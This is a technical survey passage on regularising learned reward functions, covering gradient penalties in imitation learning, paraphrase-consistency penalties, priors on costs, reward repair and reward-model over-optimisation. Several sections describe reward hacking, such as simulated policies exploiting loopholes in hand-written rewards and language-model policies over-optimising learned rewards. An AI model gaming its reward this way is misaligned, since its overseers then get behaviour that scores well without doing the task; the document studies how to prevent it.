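A slight shift in a sensor reading or a reworded sentence can change the reward abruptly. Engineers can limit this sensitivity by penalising the slope of the reward with respect to its inputs for robots, or score differences between paraphrases for text.

### Lipschitz continuity

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. For a reward $r$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, this means

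$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le k\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

The smallest $k$ that works is the Lipschitz constant, the reward's steepest slope. If a gripper's reward jumps from 0 to 1 as it moves 0.01 metres towards a cup, the slope is 100 and $k$ must be at least 100. The same jump has a slope of 1 if distance is measured in centimetres, so a limit on $k$ means little until engineers have put all the inputs on a common scale.

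A limit on the slope over inputs also limits change over time. If the robot's state moves by at most 0.05 from one moment to the next and $k$ is 2, the reward can't change by more than 0.1 in that time. The reverse doesn't hold, since Finn and colleagues' second-difference penalty allows a sharp drop a millimetre to one side of a recorded trajectory. The constants measured for TDRM likewise come from neighbouring steps of one solution, so they don't measure how much the reward changes between two wordings of the same step.

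### The gradient penalty

Most work on slope limits for robots concerns adversarial imitation learning, where the reward comes from a classifier trained alongside the policy. The classifier $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert. A common reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is high where the policy resembles the expert. With few demonstrations, the classifier can memorise them, giving the reward narrow peaks at the recorded states and actions.

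Researchers borrowed the remedy from image generation. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, an earlier method confined every network weight to a fixed interval, a crude way to control the slope. The gradient penalty acts on the slope itself:

1. Draw a state-action pair $x_E$ from the expert and a pair $x_\pi$ from the policy.
2. Mix them in a random proportion $u$ between 0 and 1, which gives $\hat x = u\,x_E + (1-u)\,x_\pi$.
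3. Compute the gradient of $D$ at $\hat x$. Its length is the steepest slope at that point.
4. Add $\lambda\,(\lVert\nabla D(\hat x)\rVert - k)^2$ to the classifier's loss.

The usual settings are $k=1$ and $\lambda=10$. With these, a slope of 3 adds 40 to the loss and a slope of 0.5 adds 2.5, so the penalty also discourages flatness. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) tried a one-sided version that penalises only slopes above $k$ and got similar results. Setting $k=0$ worked badly unless $\lambda$ was very small, because a flat classifier gives the policy no guidance.

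The limit holds only near the sampled points. If the line from $x_\pi$ to $x_E$ has length 1 and the classifier's output jumps within a stretch of 0.01, a batch of 64 random points on that line misses the jump about half the time. The penalty also never applies to behaviour far from all such lines.

The penalty limits the slope of the classifier $D$, but the reward is $-\log(1-D)$, whose slope is that of $D$ divided by $1-D$. The reward is therefore twice as steep as the classifier at $D=0.5$ and 100 times as steep at $D=0.99$. Blondé and colleagues argue that the policy's own behaviour seldom scores that high, which would keep the reward's slope bounded in practice.

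### The claim that a slope limit is necessary

"Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" argues that off-policy imitation works well only if the reward is locally Lipschitz continuous. Off-policy learning reuses stored experience from earlier versions of the policy, so it needs much less practice. The tests used simulated robots and up to ten demonstrations per task, each thinned to about 50 state-action pairs.

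Without the gradient penalty, the policies collected almost no reward. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input, helped slightly. Adding randomly softened expert labels helped much more, but the policies still performed far worse than the expert. With the gradient penalty, they performed nearly as well as the expert, and the improvement was large in every task except the easiest.

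In on-policy learning, which uses only fresh experience, the policies succeeded without the penalty. With it, they peaked sooner in three of the five tasks, including Humanoid, the hardest, and later in the other two.

Blondé and colleagues also varied where the penalty applies and measured how well the classifier's slope stayed within the limit at the policy's own actions. Their score is $\exp(-\max(0, \text{slope}-1)^2)$, which is 1 within the limit, 0.99 at a slope of 1.1 and 0.37 at a slope of 2.

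| Where the penalty applies | Slope score | Policy's return |
|---|---|---|
| Between expert and policy samples | close to 1 | highest in all but the easiest task |
| Around expert samples, with noise | 0.1 to 0.7 | lower and less stable |
| Around policy samples, with noise | 0.1 to 0.7 | lower and less stable |
| Nowhere | close to 0 | lowest |

Changing λ from 0.001 to 10 produced the same pattern, with higher scores accompanying higher returns. The researchers suggest that mixing the samples makes the reward rise gradually from the policy's current behaviour to the expert's.

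The comparison with noise is less informative than it looks, because it didn't test smoothing close to the data. The noise had a variance of 10 in each of Humanoid's 393 dimensions, so a typical noisy point lies about 63 units from the original, although the set-up clips each observed quantity to between −5 and 5.

The spectral normalisation result also complicates the claim. If the normalisation covered every layer and the activations added no slope, the network's slope before the final logistic function was at most 1. The slope of $D$ was then at most 1/4, and that of the reward at most 1, everywhere. Policies trained on this reward still did badly. Either the limit was so strict that the reward became too flat to guide them, or the gradient penalty helped for some reason other than limiting the slope.

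### From the reward's slope to the value's slope

The off-policy method may need smoother rewards because it trains its value function by temporal-difference learning, so a peak in the reward can pass directly into the value function's predictions. The on-policy method averages rewards over whole attempts, which reduces the effect of any single peak.

The effect on the value function depends on the environment. Take two nearby starting points and let $L_r$ be the reward's Lipschitz constant. If each step multiplies the distance between the two trajectories by at most $L_p$, the value's slope is at most

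$$L_r\,(1 + \gamma L_p + \gamma^2 L_p^2 + \dots) = \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_p},$$

provided that $\gamma L_p$ is below 1. Chaudhary and Ravindran (2021), in *Smooth Imitation Learning via Smooth Costs and Smooth Policies*, proved this bound for the value of the best policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value can be 9 times as steep as the reward if $L_p$ is 0.9 and 100 times as steep if $L_p$ is 1. Once $L_p$ exceeds about 1.01, there is no bound at all. A walking robot close to falling is a likely example, since a slight difference in balance soon becomes a large one. A smooth reward therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth value function.

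Blondé and colleagues give a tighter bound on the value's slope, $L_r/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2 C}$, where $C$ measures how fast differences grow, but their proof contains an error. It treats the square of a sum as no larger than the sum of the squares, which is false when the terms have the same sign. For example, if the state never changes, the reward equals the state, and $\gamma = 0.99$, then $C$ is 1 and the value's slope is 100, but their formula gives a maximum of 7.1.

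### Later tests of the claim

Chaudhary and Ravindran wanted policies whose actions change little when the state changes slightly. For each sampled state, they search a small region around it for the point where the learned cost differs most from the cost at that state, then penalise the difference. They apply a similar penalty to the policy. With both penalties, the average slope of the policy's actions fell from 12.9 to 7.8 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and from 117 to 36 on the two-legged Walker2d. They didn't report the slope of the learned cost.

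The ablation on Hopper separates the effects of the two penalties. Smoothing only the cost gave the highest return, 3,715, but did not make the policy smooth. Without the policy penalty, the slope of the actions stayed between about 68 and 78 at every cost weight, including zero. With a small policy penalty, the slope fell to 9.6 and the return to 3,643. So the cost penalty may have helped the policy learn, but the policy penalty made its actions smooth. With neither penalty, the slope was 12.9 in the main comparison but 68 in the ablation, so slopes are comparable only within each experiment.

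A much larger study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), found that explicit regularisation was unnecessary for excellent results on easier tasks, but that regularisation mattered on Humanoid and harder tasks. The study trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks and compared seven ways to regularise the classifier. Spectral normalisation was best overall, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay often performed equally well.

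Orsini and colleagues also found that the best regulariser depends strongly on the classifier's learning rate, and that the best rate may be 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. An experiment that removes the penalty without retuning the learning rate can therefore make the penalty seem more necessary than it is. In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also limit the slope indirectly. This is plausible, but measuring the slope in agents trained with dropout alone would test the claim better.

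More recent work keeps the slope limit but doesn't always enforce it with a gradient penalty. *Noise-Guided Transport* (Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2025) replaces the classifier with two networks. The first has fixed random weights. The second is trained to match the first's output on expert data and to differ from it on the policy's data, and a close match earns a high reward. Spectral normalisation limits the slope with little extra computation, whereas a gradient penalty roughly doubles the computation in the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients.

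With two networks of slope 1 and a matching loss of slope 1, the guaranteed limit on the mismatch is 2, but their theory requires 1. They report that staying roughly in that region was enough. The method learned to control the simulated humanoid from as few as 20 recorded transitions. The older off-policy adversarial methods in their comparison still needed the gradient penalty. This supports the 2020 finding for those methods, though both studies have the same first author.

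*Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (2025) also uses the penalty, with a target slope of 1, but applies it to learned features of camera images. This avoids measuring distance in pixels, where a change in lighting may make a larger difference than a dropped cup. In theoretical work, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) derives fast learning rates for adversarial imitation by penalising the squared size of the reward rather than its slope.

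### Scoring paraphrases alike

Text has no obvious measure of distance. Changing one digit can make an answer wrong, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and leave the quality unchanged. Engineers therefore have to choose which texts count as close to each other.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, first measured the problem by applying 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench comparisons, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. None of these edits should change which response is better. Yet accuracy fell for all the leading reward models they tested, sometimes below chance. Of seven conventional reward models, the one that was most accurate before the edits lost its lead under 18 of the 28 kinds of edit.

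They then trained a model on human ratings $s$ with a penalty for scoring a response $y$ differently from its paraphrase $\tilde y$:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $\alpha$, which corresponds to λ, was 10. Suppose that training on the ratings alone would make the model add 1 point for a stock phrase, and that the paraphrase removes the phrase. The best bonus $v$ then minimises $(v-1)^2 + 10v^2$, which gives 1/11, or about 0.09. Features that paraphrasing doesn't change keep their full weight.

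The table compares this model with one trained on the ratings alone and one that uses the paraphrases simply as extra rated examples.

| Category | Original pairs: ratings only | Original pairs: penalty | Edited pairs: ratings only | Edited pairs: extra examples | Edited pairs: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
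| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 69.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy on edited pairs by 3 to 4 points in three categories and lowered it by 2 points in safety. It lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 2 to 6 points. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the edited pairs, because models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. They also report that the drop in accuracy from original to edited pairs shrank in every category. That measure can mislead, since in safety the drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points only because accuracy fell more on the original pairs than on the edited ones.

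Training used only paraphrases, but on difficult chat and reasoning it helped mostly with other edits. With paraphrases, the drop hardly changed on difficult chat (from 6.6 to 6.4 points) and grew slightly on reasoning (from 4.9 to 5.5).

When the model picked the best of 64 responses, an AI judge preferred its choices to those of the ratings-only model in up to 59% of cases. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the paraphrases, so any bias it has toward certain wording may have affected both training and testing. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used reWordBench to compare newer training methods on Gemma and Qwen models.

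### Where the reward should be sharp

Some small input changes should change the reward a lot. Suppose a robot arm's reward should fall from 1 to 0 when it touches a glass. With a slope limit of 10 per metre, the fall must be spread over at least 10 centimetres. If the fall ends at the moment of contact, the arm loses reward in safe positions and may avoid reaching past the glass. If it is centred on contact, touching the glass still earns half the reward. A gradient penalty is softer than a strict limit, so enough collision data can make the fall steeper, but it will still be more gradual than it should be.

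Some blurring is useful during training. A gradual fall in reward gives the policy a signal before contact, and Blondé and colleagues cite earlier work which found that value networks learn sharp changes in reward poorly. But designers can keep the boundary sharp by giving the model an input that marks it. If a contact sensor reads 0 or 1, the model's inputs just before and after contact are at least 1 unit apart, however little the arm has moved. A limit of $k$ then allows the reward to drop by $k$ at contact, and rescaling the sensor to read 0 or 10 allows a drop of $10k$.

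Imitation methods already treat the end of an attempt this way. Blondé and colleagues mark it explicitly so that the classifier can distinguish a fall from reaching the time limit. Orsini and colleagues found that an explicit end state is crucial in tasks where attempts vary in length. If a collision must never happen, a separate rule that stops the arm is safer than any learned reward.

A wrong digit is less of a problem for the paraphrase penalty than for a general slope limit, because the penalty applies only to pairs that engineers supply. But if the paraphrasing model miscopies 76 as 67, the penalty trains the reward model to ignore the error. Wu and colleagues checked a small sample of paraphrases by hand but can't guarantee that every one kept the original meaning. For maths, engineers can discard paraphrases whose final answer has changed. They can also judge correctness mostly with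 an exact check of the answer, as in the TDRM experiments.

A reward model may also seem sensitive to errors when it is responding to format. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution always puts its answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always uses an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Changing only a digit while keeping the format fixed would show how much of the remaining accuracy depends on the answer itself.

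## Tying the reward to earlier knowledge

The penalties described so far favour general properties such as smoothness, whatever the task. Engineers usually have something more specific to start from, such as a hand-written reward that mostly works, prices that suggest what an action costs, or a language model that already represents text well. A penalty can keep the learned reward close to such a source, on the assumption that the source is roughly right.

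### How many comparisons overrule a wrong prior

Suppose a reward model has a single parameter, the score gap $d$ between routes A and B. The designer believes that B is better and sets a prior gap of −2, which predicts that 12% of people prefer A. In fact 75% do, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1. With $n$ comparisons, of which a share $p$ favour A, the objective is

$$-n\big[p\log\sigma(d) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)\big] + \lambda(d+2)^2.$$

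Setting its derivative to zero gives $n(p-\sigma(d)) = 2\lambda(d+2)$. The table solves this for $p = 0.75$ and $\lambda = 5$.

| Comparisons | Best gap | Predicted share preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| 20 | −1.0 | 26% |
| 80 | 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 72% |

After 80 comparisons the model gives both options the same reward, and with more it ranks A first. In general, A has to win $8\lambda$ more comparisons than it loses, which is 40 here. That lead would take 50 comparisons if 90% of people preferred A, and 2,000 if 51% did. Real labels also vary by chance, so a 95% chance of getting the order right takes about 110 comparisons when 75% of people prefer A.

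The data eventually outweigh the earlier knowledge only because this objective sums the losses. If it averaged them, as the loss at the start of this report does, $n$ would drop out of the equation, and with $\lambda = 5$ the gap would stay at −1.94 however many people voted. Engineers who average the loss have to lower $\lambda$ as the dataset grows if they want the data to outweigh the earlier knowledge.

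### A prior cost for every action

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, apply a squared-distance penalty to demonstrations. They give every action $a$ in every state $s$ a cost $c(s,a)$ between −1 and 1 and start from a guess $\hat c$. The method minimises

$$\alpha\,\lVert c-\hat c\rVert^2 + \big[J_c(\pi_E) - \min_\pi J_c(\pi)\big],$$

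where $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected discounted cost of policy $\pi$ and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The bracket measures how far the expert falls short of the best policy under the cost $c$, and α plays the part of λ.

If the expert is optimal for some cost, many costs make the bracket zero, and a very small α selects the one closest to the guess. A larger α can also select costs under which the expert is less than optimal.

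The condition for the minimum shows where the learned cost departs from the guess:

$$c(s,a) = \hat c(s,a) + \frac{\mu_A(s,a)-\mu_E(s,a)}{2\alpha},$$

cut off at −1 and 1. Here $\mu_E$ and $\mu_A$ are the discounted shares of time that the expert and the learned policy spend on that action in that state. The cost rises where the learned policy goes more often than the expert, and stays at the guess where neither goes.

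If α, the weight on the initial guess, is too large, the learned cost barely penalises obstacles that the guess missed. Suppose the guess gives an obstacle a cost of zero, the expert never touches it, and the learned policy hits it 0.2% of the time. The formula then adds 1 to the obstacle's cost when α = 0.001, 0.1 when α = 0.01, and only 0.01 when α = 0.1.

Junca and Leiva saw the same pattern in a grid world where obstacles have a cost of 1, goals have a cost of −1 and wind sometimes blows the agent off course. Their guess contained a random half of the obstacles and goals. As α increased, stray costs disappeared from the open cells and the main obstacles stood out more. When α was too large, obstacles also faded in areas that the demonstrations seldom reached. At α = 0.001 and 0.005, the learned policy closely resembled the one learned without a guess, so a more accurate cost map didn't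 necessarily change behaviour.

In a second test, a shop decides how much stock to order. The expert overestimates the cost of holding stock and keeps too little. With α = 0.1, the method recovered the following values.

| | True | Expert's belief | Guess | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering cost | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Holding cost | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Selling price | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14.1 |

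The ordering cost moved towards its true value, but the holding cost moved towards the expert's mistake. The learned policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels. All three learned values are close to the guess, so most of this success may come from the guess rather than the expert.

With an optimal expert and the same α, the error in the learned cost grew with the error in the guess. A shortage of demonstrations didn't cause this, because the algorithm could sample the expert's behaviour as often as it needed. Many costs fit the demonstrations equally well, and adding demonstrations doesn't increase the weight of the expert term. Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose α.

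### Correcting a hand-written reward

A hand-written reward often fails in only a few places, which a policy exploits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the hand-written reward and adds a learned correction $g$, giving $r_{\text{hand}} + g$. In each round, the method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), trains a policy on the current reward, collects comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, and refits the correction. The reference policy might be a rough copy of human behaviour.

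The loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \underset{\text{agree}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau^{+})^2 + g(\tau^{-})^2\big] + \lambda_2 \underset{\text{disagree}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau^{+})^2\big],$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a trajectory, and $L_{\text{pref}}$ is a sum over all comparisons. "Agree" covers the pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks as the labeller does, and "disagree" covers the rest. On the pairs that agree, the penalty discourages any correction. On the pairs that disagree, it applies only to the preferred trajectory, so lowering the reward of the bad behaviour is cheaper than raising the reward of the better one.

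The direction of the correction affects what the policy tries next. Consider a choice between three actions.

| Action | Hand-written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit a loophole | 10 | 0 |
| Follow the reference policy | 5 | 5 |
| Best action | 8 | 9 |

The first policy exploits the loophole, and the labeller prefers the reference. If training raises the reference's reward above 10, the next policy copies the reference and never tries the best action. If training instead lowers the loophole's reward below 5, the next policy picks the best action.

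The same penalties can also end the search too early. For example, a fourth action might have a hand-written reward of 7 and a true reward of 12. Once the policy picks the action worth 9, it beats the reference, as the hand-written reward predicted. The penalty then discourages further changes, so the policy never tries the fourth action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example themselves.

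The second penalty suits hand-written rewards that are too high. It applies to the total correction over a trajectory, so corrections of +5 and −5 within the same trajectory cancel out and incur no penalty.

In the experiments, both penalty weights are 10 divided by the number of comparisons that the hand-written reward ranks correctly. A round in the pandemic task adds 6,241 comparisons, so if the hand-written reward ranks half of them correctly, the weights are about 0.003. Because the data loss is summed over all comparisons, the penalties then mainly affect which correction is chosen among those that fit about equally well.

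Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks:

- **Pandemic.** The policy sets lockdown levels. The hand-written reward leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, so the policy keeps them strict even when infections are low.
- **Glucose.** The policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. The hand-written reward puts saving money ahead of health.
- **Traffic.** The policy steers automated cars joining a motorway. The hand-written reward is average speed, so the cars block the slip road to keep the motorway fast.
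- **Tomatoes.** The policy waters plants in a small grid world. The hand-written reward also pays for visiting a sprinkler that only makes the plants look watered.

PBRR matched or beat all the alternatives in every task, including learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction without the penalties. With nine runs per method, its lead over every alternative was statistically significant in at least one round of every task except traffic. The labels came from the true reward rather than from people, so the tests don't show how well the method works with human judgements. It would also be hard to get people to make 6,241 comparisons between whole pandemics.

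Removing both penalties made the results worse and less stable in all four tasks. Removing only one hurt the results in two of them. Removing the penalty on pairs that agree did more damage in the pandemic task, and removing the penalty on pairs that disagree did more damage in the glucose task.

The glucose result is surprising because the hand-written reward there is too harsh on good treatment rather than too generous, so the penalty must help for another reason. In the tomato task, the unpenalised correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the new policy copied that behaviour. The penalty may prevent the same thing in the glucose task.

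PBRR depends more on the hand-written reward than on the reference policy. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the usual one, but PBRR didn't reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task when a random network replaced the hand-written reward. Training a new policy for much longer on the repaired reward improved results in the pandemic task but eventually worsened them in the glucose task, so a repaired reward can still be over-optimised.

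Knowledge can also come from the labellers' reasons. In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) asked people to explain their preferences between robot trajectories and used a language model to pick out features, such as the distance to people, from the explanations. Two extra terms in the loss are meant to raise the reward at moments people praised and lower it at moments they criticised. As printed, both terms have the wrong sign, so minimising the loss would do the opposite.

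### Preserving a language model's features

For text, there is seldom a hand-written reward worth keeping. Engineers instead trust the pretrained network, whose hidden states already capture a great deal about language. Replacing its output layer with a randomly initialised reward head can distort those hidden states, because the first gradients depend on the head's random weights.

Yang and colleagues designed GRM, short for Generalizable Reward Model, to prevent this in 2024. It keeps the original language-model head, which predicts the next token, next to the new reward head. Both heads read the same hidden states, and the loss is

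$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pref}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}.$$

The second term trains the language-model head on the responses in the preference data. This is based on the assumption that hidden states that are good for writing text are also good for judging it.

Yang and colleagues derive the text loss from a game against an adversary. The reward model has to fit the preferences while a policy $\pi$ looks for high scores without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

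$$\min_r\; L_{\text{pref}}(r) + \kappa \max_\pi \Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

KL measures how far the two distributions differ, β sets the price of straying, and κ sets how much the adversary counts. The adversary's best policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

and it achieves a value of $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z$ again makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose β is 1, one response has a probability of 1% under the reference model, and all the others score 0. If the rare response scores 3, the adversary gains 0.17, and if it scores 10, the adversary gains 5.4. The adversarial term therefore discourages very high scores for unusual text.

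Two steps lead from here to losses that engineers can compute:

1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. If the preferred responses have an average score of zero, the adversary's average value equals $-\beta$ times the average of $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses. Since the reference model is fixed, lowering that value means making the preferred responses more probable under $\pi^*$. This is an imitation loss, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
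2. Putting the same expression for $r$ into a share of the Bradley–Terry loss cancels $Z$, because both responses answer the same prompt. The result is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

GRM departs from the derivation by replacing $\pi^*$, which the reward completely determines in the game, with a language-model head that has its own output weights. Only the shared hidden states connect this head to the reward, so it can learn to imitate the preferred responses without lowering the reward for any unusual text. The derivation therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee its robustness.

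Yang and colleagues considered penalising the reward directly with $-\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[r(x,y^{+})] + \kappa\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log Z(x)]$, where $y^{+}$ is the preferred response. This has the same form as the loss for demonstrations, with the preferred responses as the demonstrations. They rejected this penalty because calculating $Z$ requires too much computation.

They tested three versions of the text loss: DPO, DPO without the reference model to save memory, and imitation in the form $-\log\sigma(\beta\log\pi(y^{+}|x))$. With the default settings of α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the imitation version adds about 0.2 to the loss for a 200-token response whose tokens have an average log-probability of −1. The preference loss for an untrained reward head starts at 0.69, so the text loss is significant despite its small weight.

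### GRM's accuracy and over-optimisation

The table shows the percentage accuracy of reward models built on Gemma 2B and trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human preferences between answers to a fixed set of questions. Neither test set closely resembles the training data.

| Training | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 | HHH, 40,000 | MT-Bench, 40,000 | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 | HHH, 400,000 | MT-Bench, 400,000 |
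|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Average of three models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM, DPO | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| GRM, DPO without reference | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 |
| GRM, imitation | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 400,000 comparisons, the three versions perform about equally well, but with 40,000 the imitation loss is clearly best. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the imitation loss comes from the adversarial term, while the DPO loss comes only from the preference loss. A simpler explanation is that imitation requires the hidden states to predict every token of a response, whereas DPO mostly repeats what the reward head is already learning.

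A smaller experiment supports the idea that preference training damages features. With only 8,000 comparisons, a model trained in the usual way scored 65.1% on HHH-Alignment. A model with frozen hidden states, in which only the reward head was trained, scored 68.8%, and GRM scored 71.9%. With 40,000 comparisons or more, the model trained in the usual way outperformed the frozen one.

On RewardBench, the imitation version of GRM, using Mistral 7B and a single-layer reward head, raised the average score from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 comparisons and from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000. More than half of the gain with 40,000 comparisons came from the reasoning category. Label smoothing had produced a similar jump in that category, so other regularisers can achieve part of GRM's improvement there.

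To measure over-optimisation, Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. It labelled 20,000 comparisons for training the other reward models and then scored the responses those models selected. When picking the best of up to 405 responses, the plain 7B model reached a gold score of about 0.5 and GRM about 1.5. The test using reinforcement learning with PPO was demanding because the policy had no penalty for drifting from its starting model. The baselines' gold scores began to fall early in training while their learned rewards kept rising, whereas GRM's gold score rose along with its learned reward. With a quarter of the labels flipped, GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 without a large decline.

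The gold model was a Mistral 7B trained on Unified-Feedback, so a 7B reward model that preserves Mistral's features may agree with it partly because both started from Mistral. The results also favour GRM with Gemma 2B, which doesn't share that origin.

### A Bayesian prior, and how GRM has aged

GRM soon became a base for other methods. Zhou and colleagues added their regulariser for neighbouring tokens to it in 2025, and Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, used it both as a baseline and as a starting point. Their method states its prior openly. The score is

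$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k\,\Phi_k,$$

where $\theta_k \ge 0$ is how strongly factor $k$ appears in the response and $\Phi_k \ge 0$ is that factor's weight, which all responses share. Gamma distributions serve as priors on both and are meant to favour scores that depend on few factors. The assumption is that a few real qualities determine people's preferences, while accidental cues such as length spread over many factors.

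The network outputs a distribution for each $\theta_k$ instead of a single value. Training maximises the expected log-likelihood of the preferences minus η times the KL divergence between the learned distributions and the priors. η is 1 in an ordinary Bayesian fit, but Duan and colleagues use 0.00001, so the prior has almost no influence on the factors of a single response. They also report that the method beats the baseline even at extreme values of η. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the non-negative factors and the random sampling during training, not from the prior.

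The table shows accuracy in percent after training on 40,000 comparisons.

| Training | Gemma 2B: Unified-Feedback | Gemma 2B: HHH | Gemma 2B: MT-Bench | Gemma 2 2B: Unified-Feedback | Gemma 2 2B: HHH | Gemma 2 2B: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 74.5 | 84.2 | 73.3 |
| GRM, imitation | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 85.5 | 74.2 |
| Bayesian | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 77.2 | 87.8 | 76.8 |
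| Bayesian, added to GRM | 74.1 | 82.4 | 75.1 | 76.9 | 85.1 | 76.0 |

The Bayesian model beats GRM in every column, and combining the two doesn't help on these tests. GRM's advantage over the plain loss shrinks with the newer base model, Gemma 2, from 8.4 points to 1.3 on HHH-Alignment. Gemma 2 with the plain loss does better than the older Gemma with GRM on all three tests, so upgrading the base model helped more than adding the regulariser. With Gemma 2 and 400,000 comparisons, GRM and the Bayesian model are nearly level.

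On RM-Bench, with the older Gemma, GRM scored 57.1 and the plain loss 57.3, so preserving the features didn't help with subtle differences between responses. The Bayesian model scored 60.4, but almost all of its gain came from the safety category. But it relied less on length, and the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12 on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse response is longer and better formatted. Yang and colleagues report a highest RewardBench average of 87.0 for GRM, with a Llama 3 8B model, just ahead of GPT-4 as a judge at 85.9. Skywork-Reward, a later model of the same size, reached 93.1, and further training with the Bayesian method raised that to 93.6.

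The evidence from policies is weaker than the reported gains suggest. Duan and colleagues trained two policies with PPO and report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over eight benchmarks. But the averages they print for the untrained policies are lower than the averages of the eight scores in the same table, and recalculating them reduces the gains to 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two thirds of the 7.5 points come from one trivia benchmark. For the second policy, four of the five competing reward models led to a higher average. Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the first policy and its untrained version, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained policy in 51% of judgements and the untrained version in 31%.

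## Choosing the weights and testing the reward with a policy

Every penalty needs a weight λ, which engineers have to find by experiment because no formula gives it. The best value depends on the amount of data, whether the code sums or averages the loss, and details such as a robot's recording rate, so a value from a published paper is only a starting point. The last experiment has to train a policy with the reward model, because a reward model can do well on every test of its scores and still produce a bad policy.

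### A working procedure

1. **Train without penalties.** Use at least three random seeds. The spread between them shows how large a later difference has to be before it means anything.
2. **Identify the defect.** Measure the likely defects on the unpenalised models and pick the worst one that matters for the task.
3. **Add one matching term.** With two new terms at once, a better result doesn't show which of them helped.
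4. **Sweep λ over powers of ten.** Start where the term makes up about 1% of the loss and stop when the fit clearly suffers. If the data loss is 0.4 and the unpenalised model's penalty averages 120, a λ of 0.00003 is a sensible start.
5. **Plot fit against the defect.** Each λ gives one point, with held-out loss on one axis and the defect measure on the other. Held-out loss is better than accuracy here because it also responds to the size of the gaps. The useful values of λ lie where the defect has shrunk a lot and the loss has barely risen.
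6. **Repeat over seeds.** Retrain the two or three best candidates with new seeds and drop any whose advantage disappears.
7. **Train policies.** Use the remaining candidates and the unpenalised model, and let people or a stronger reward model judge the policies.

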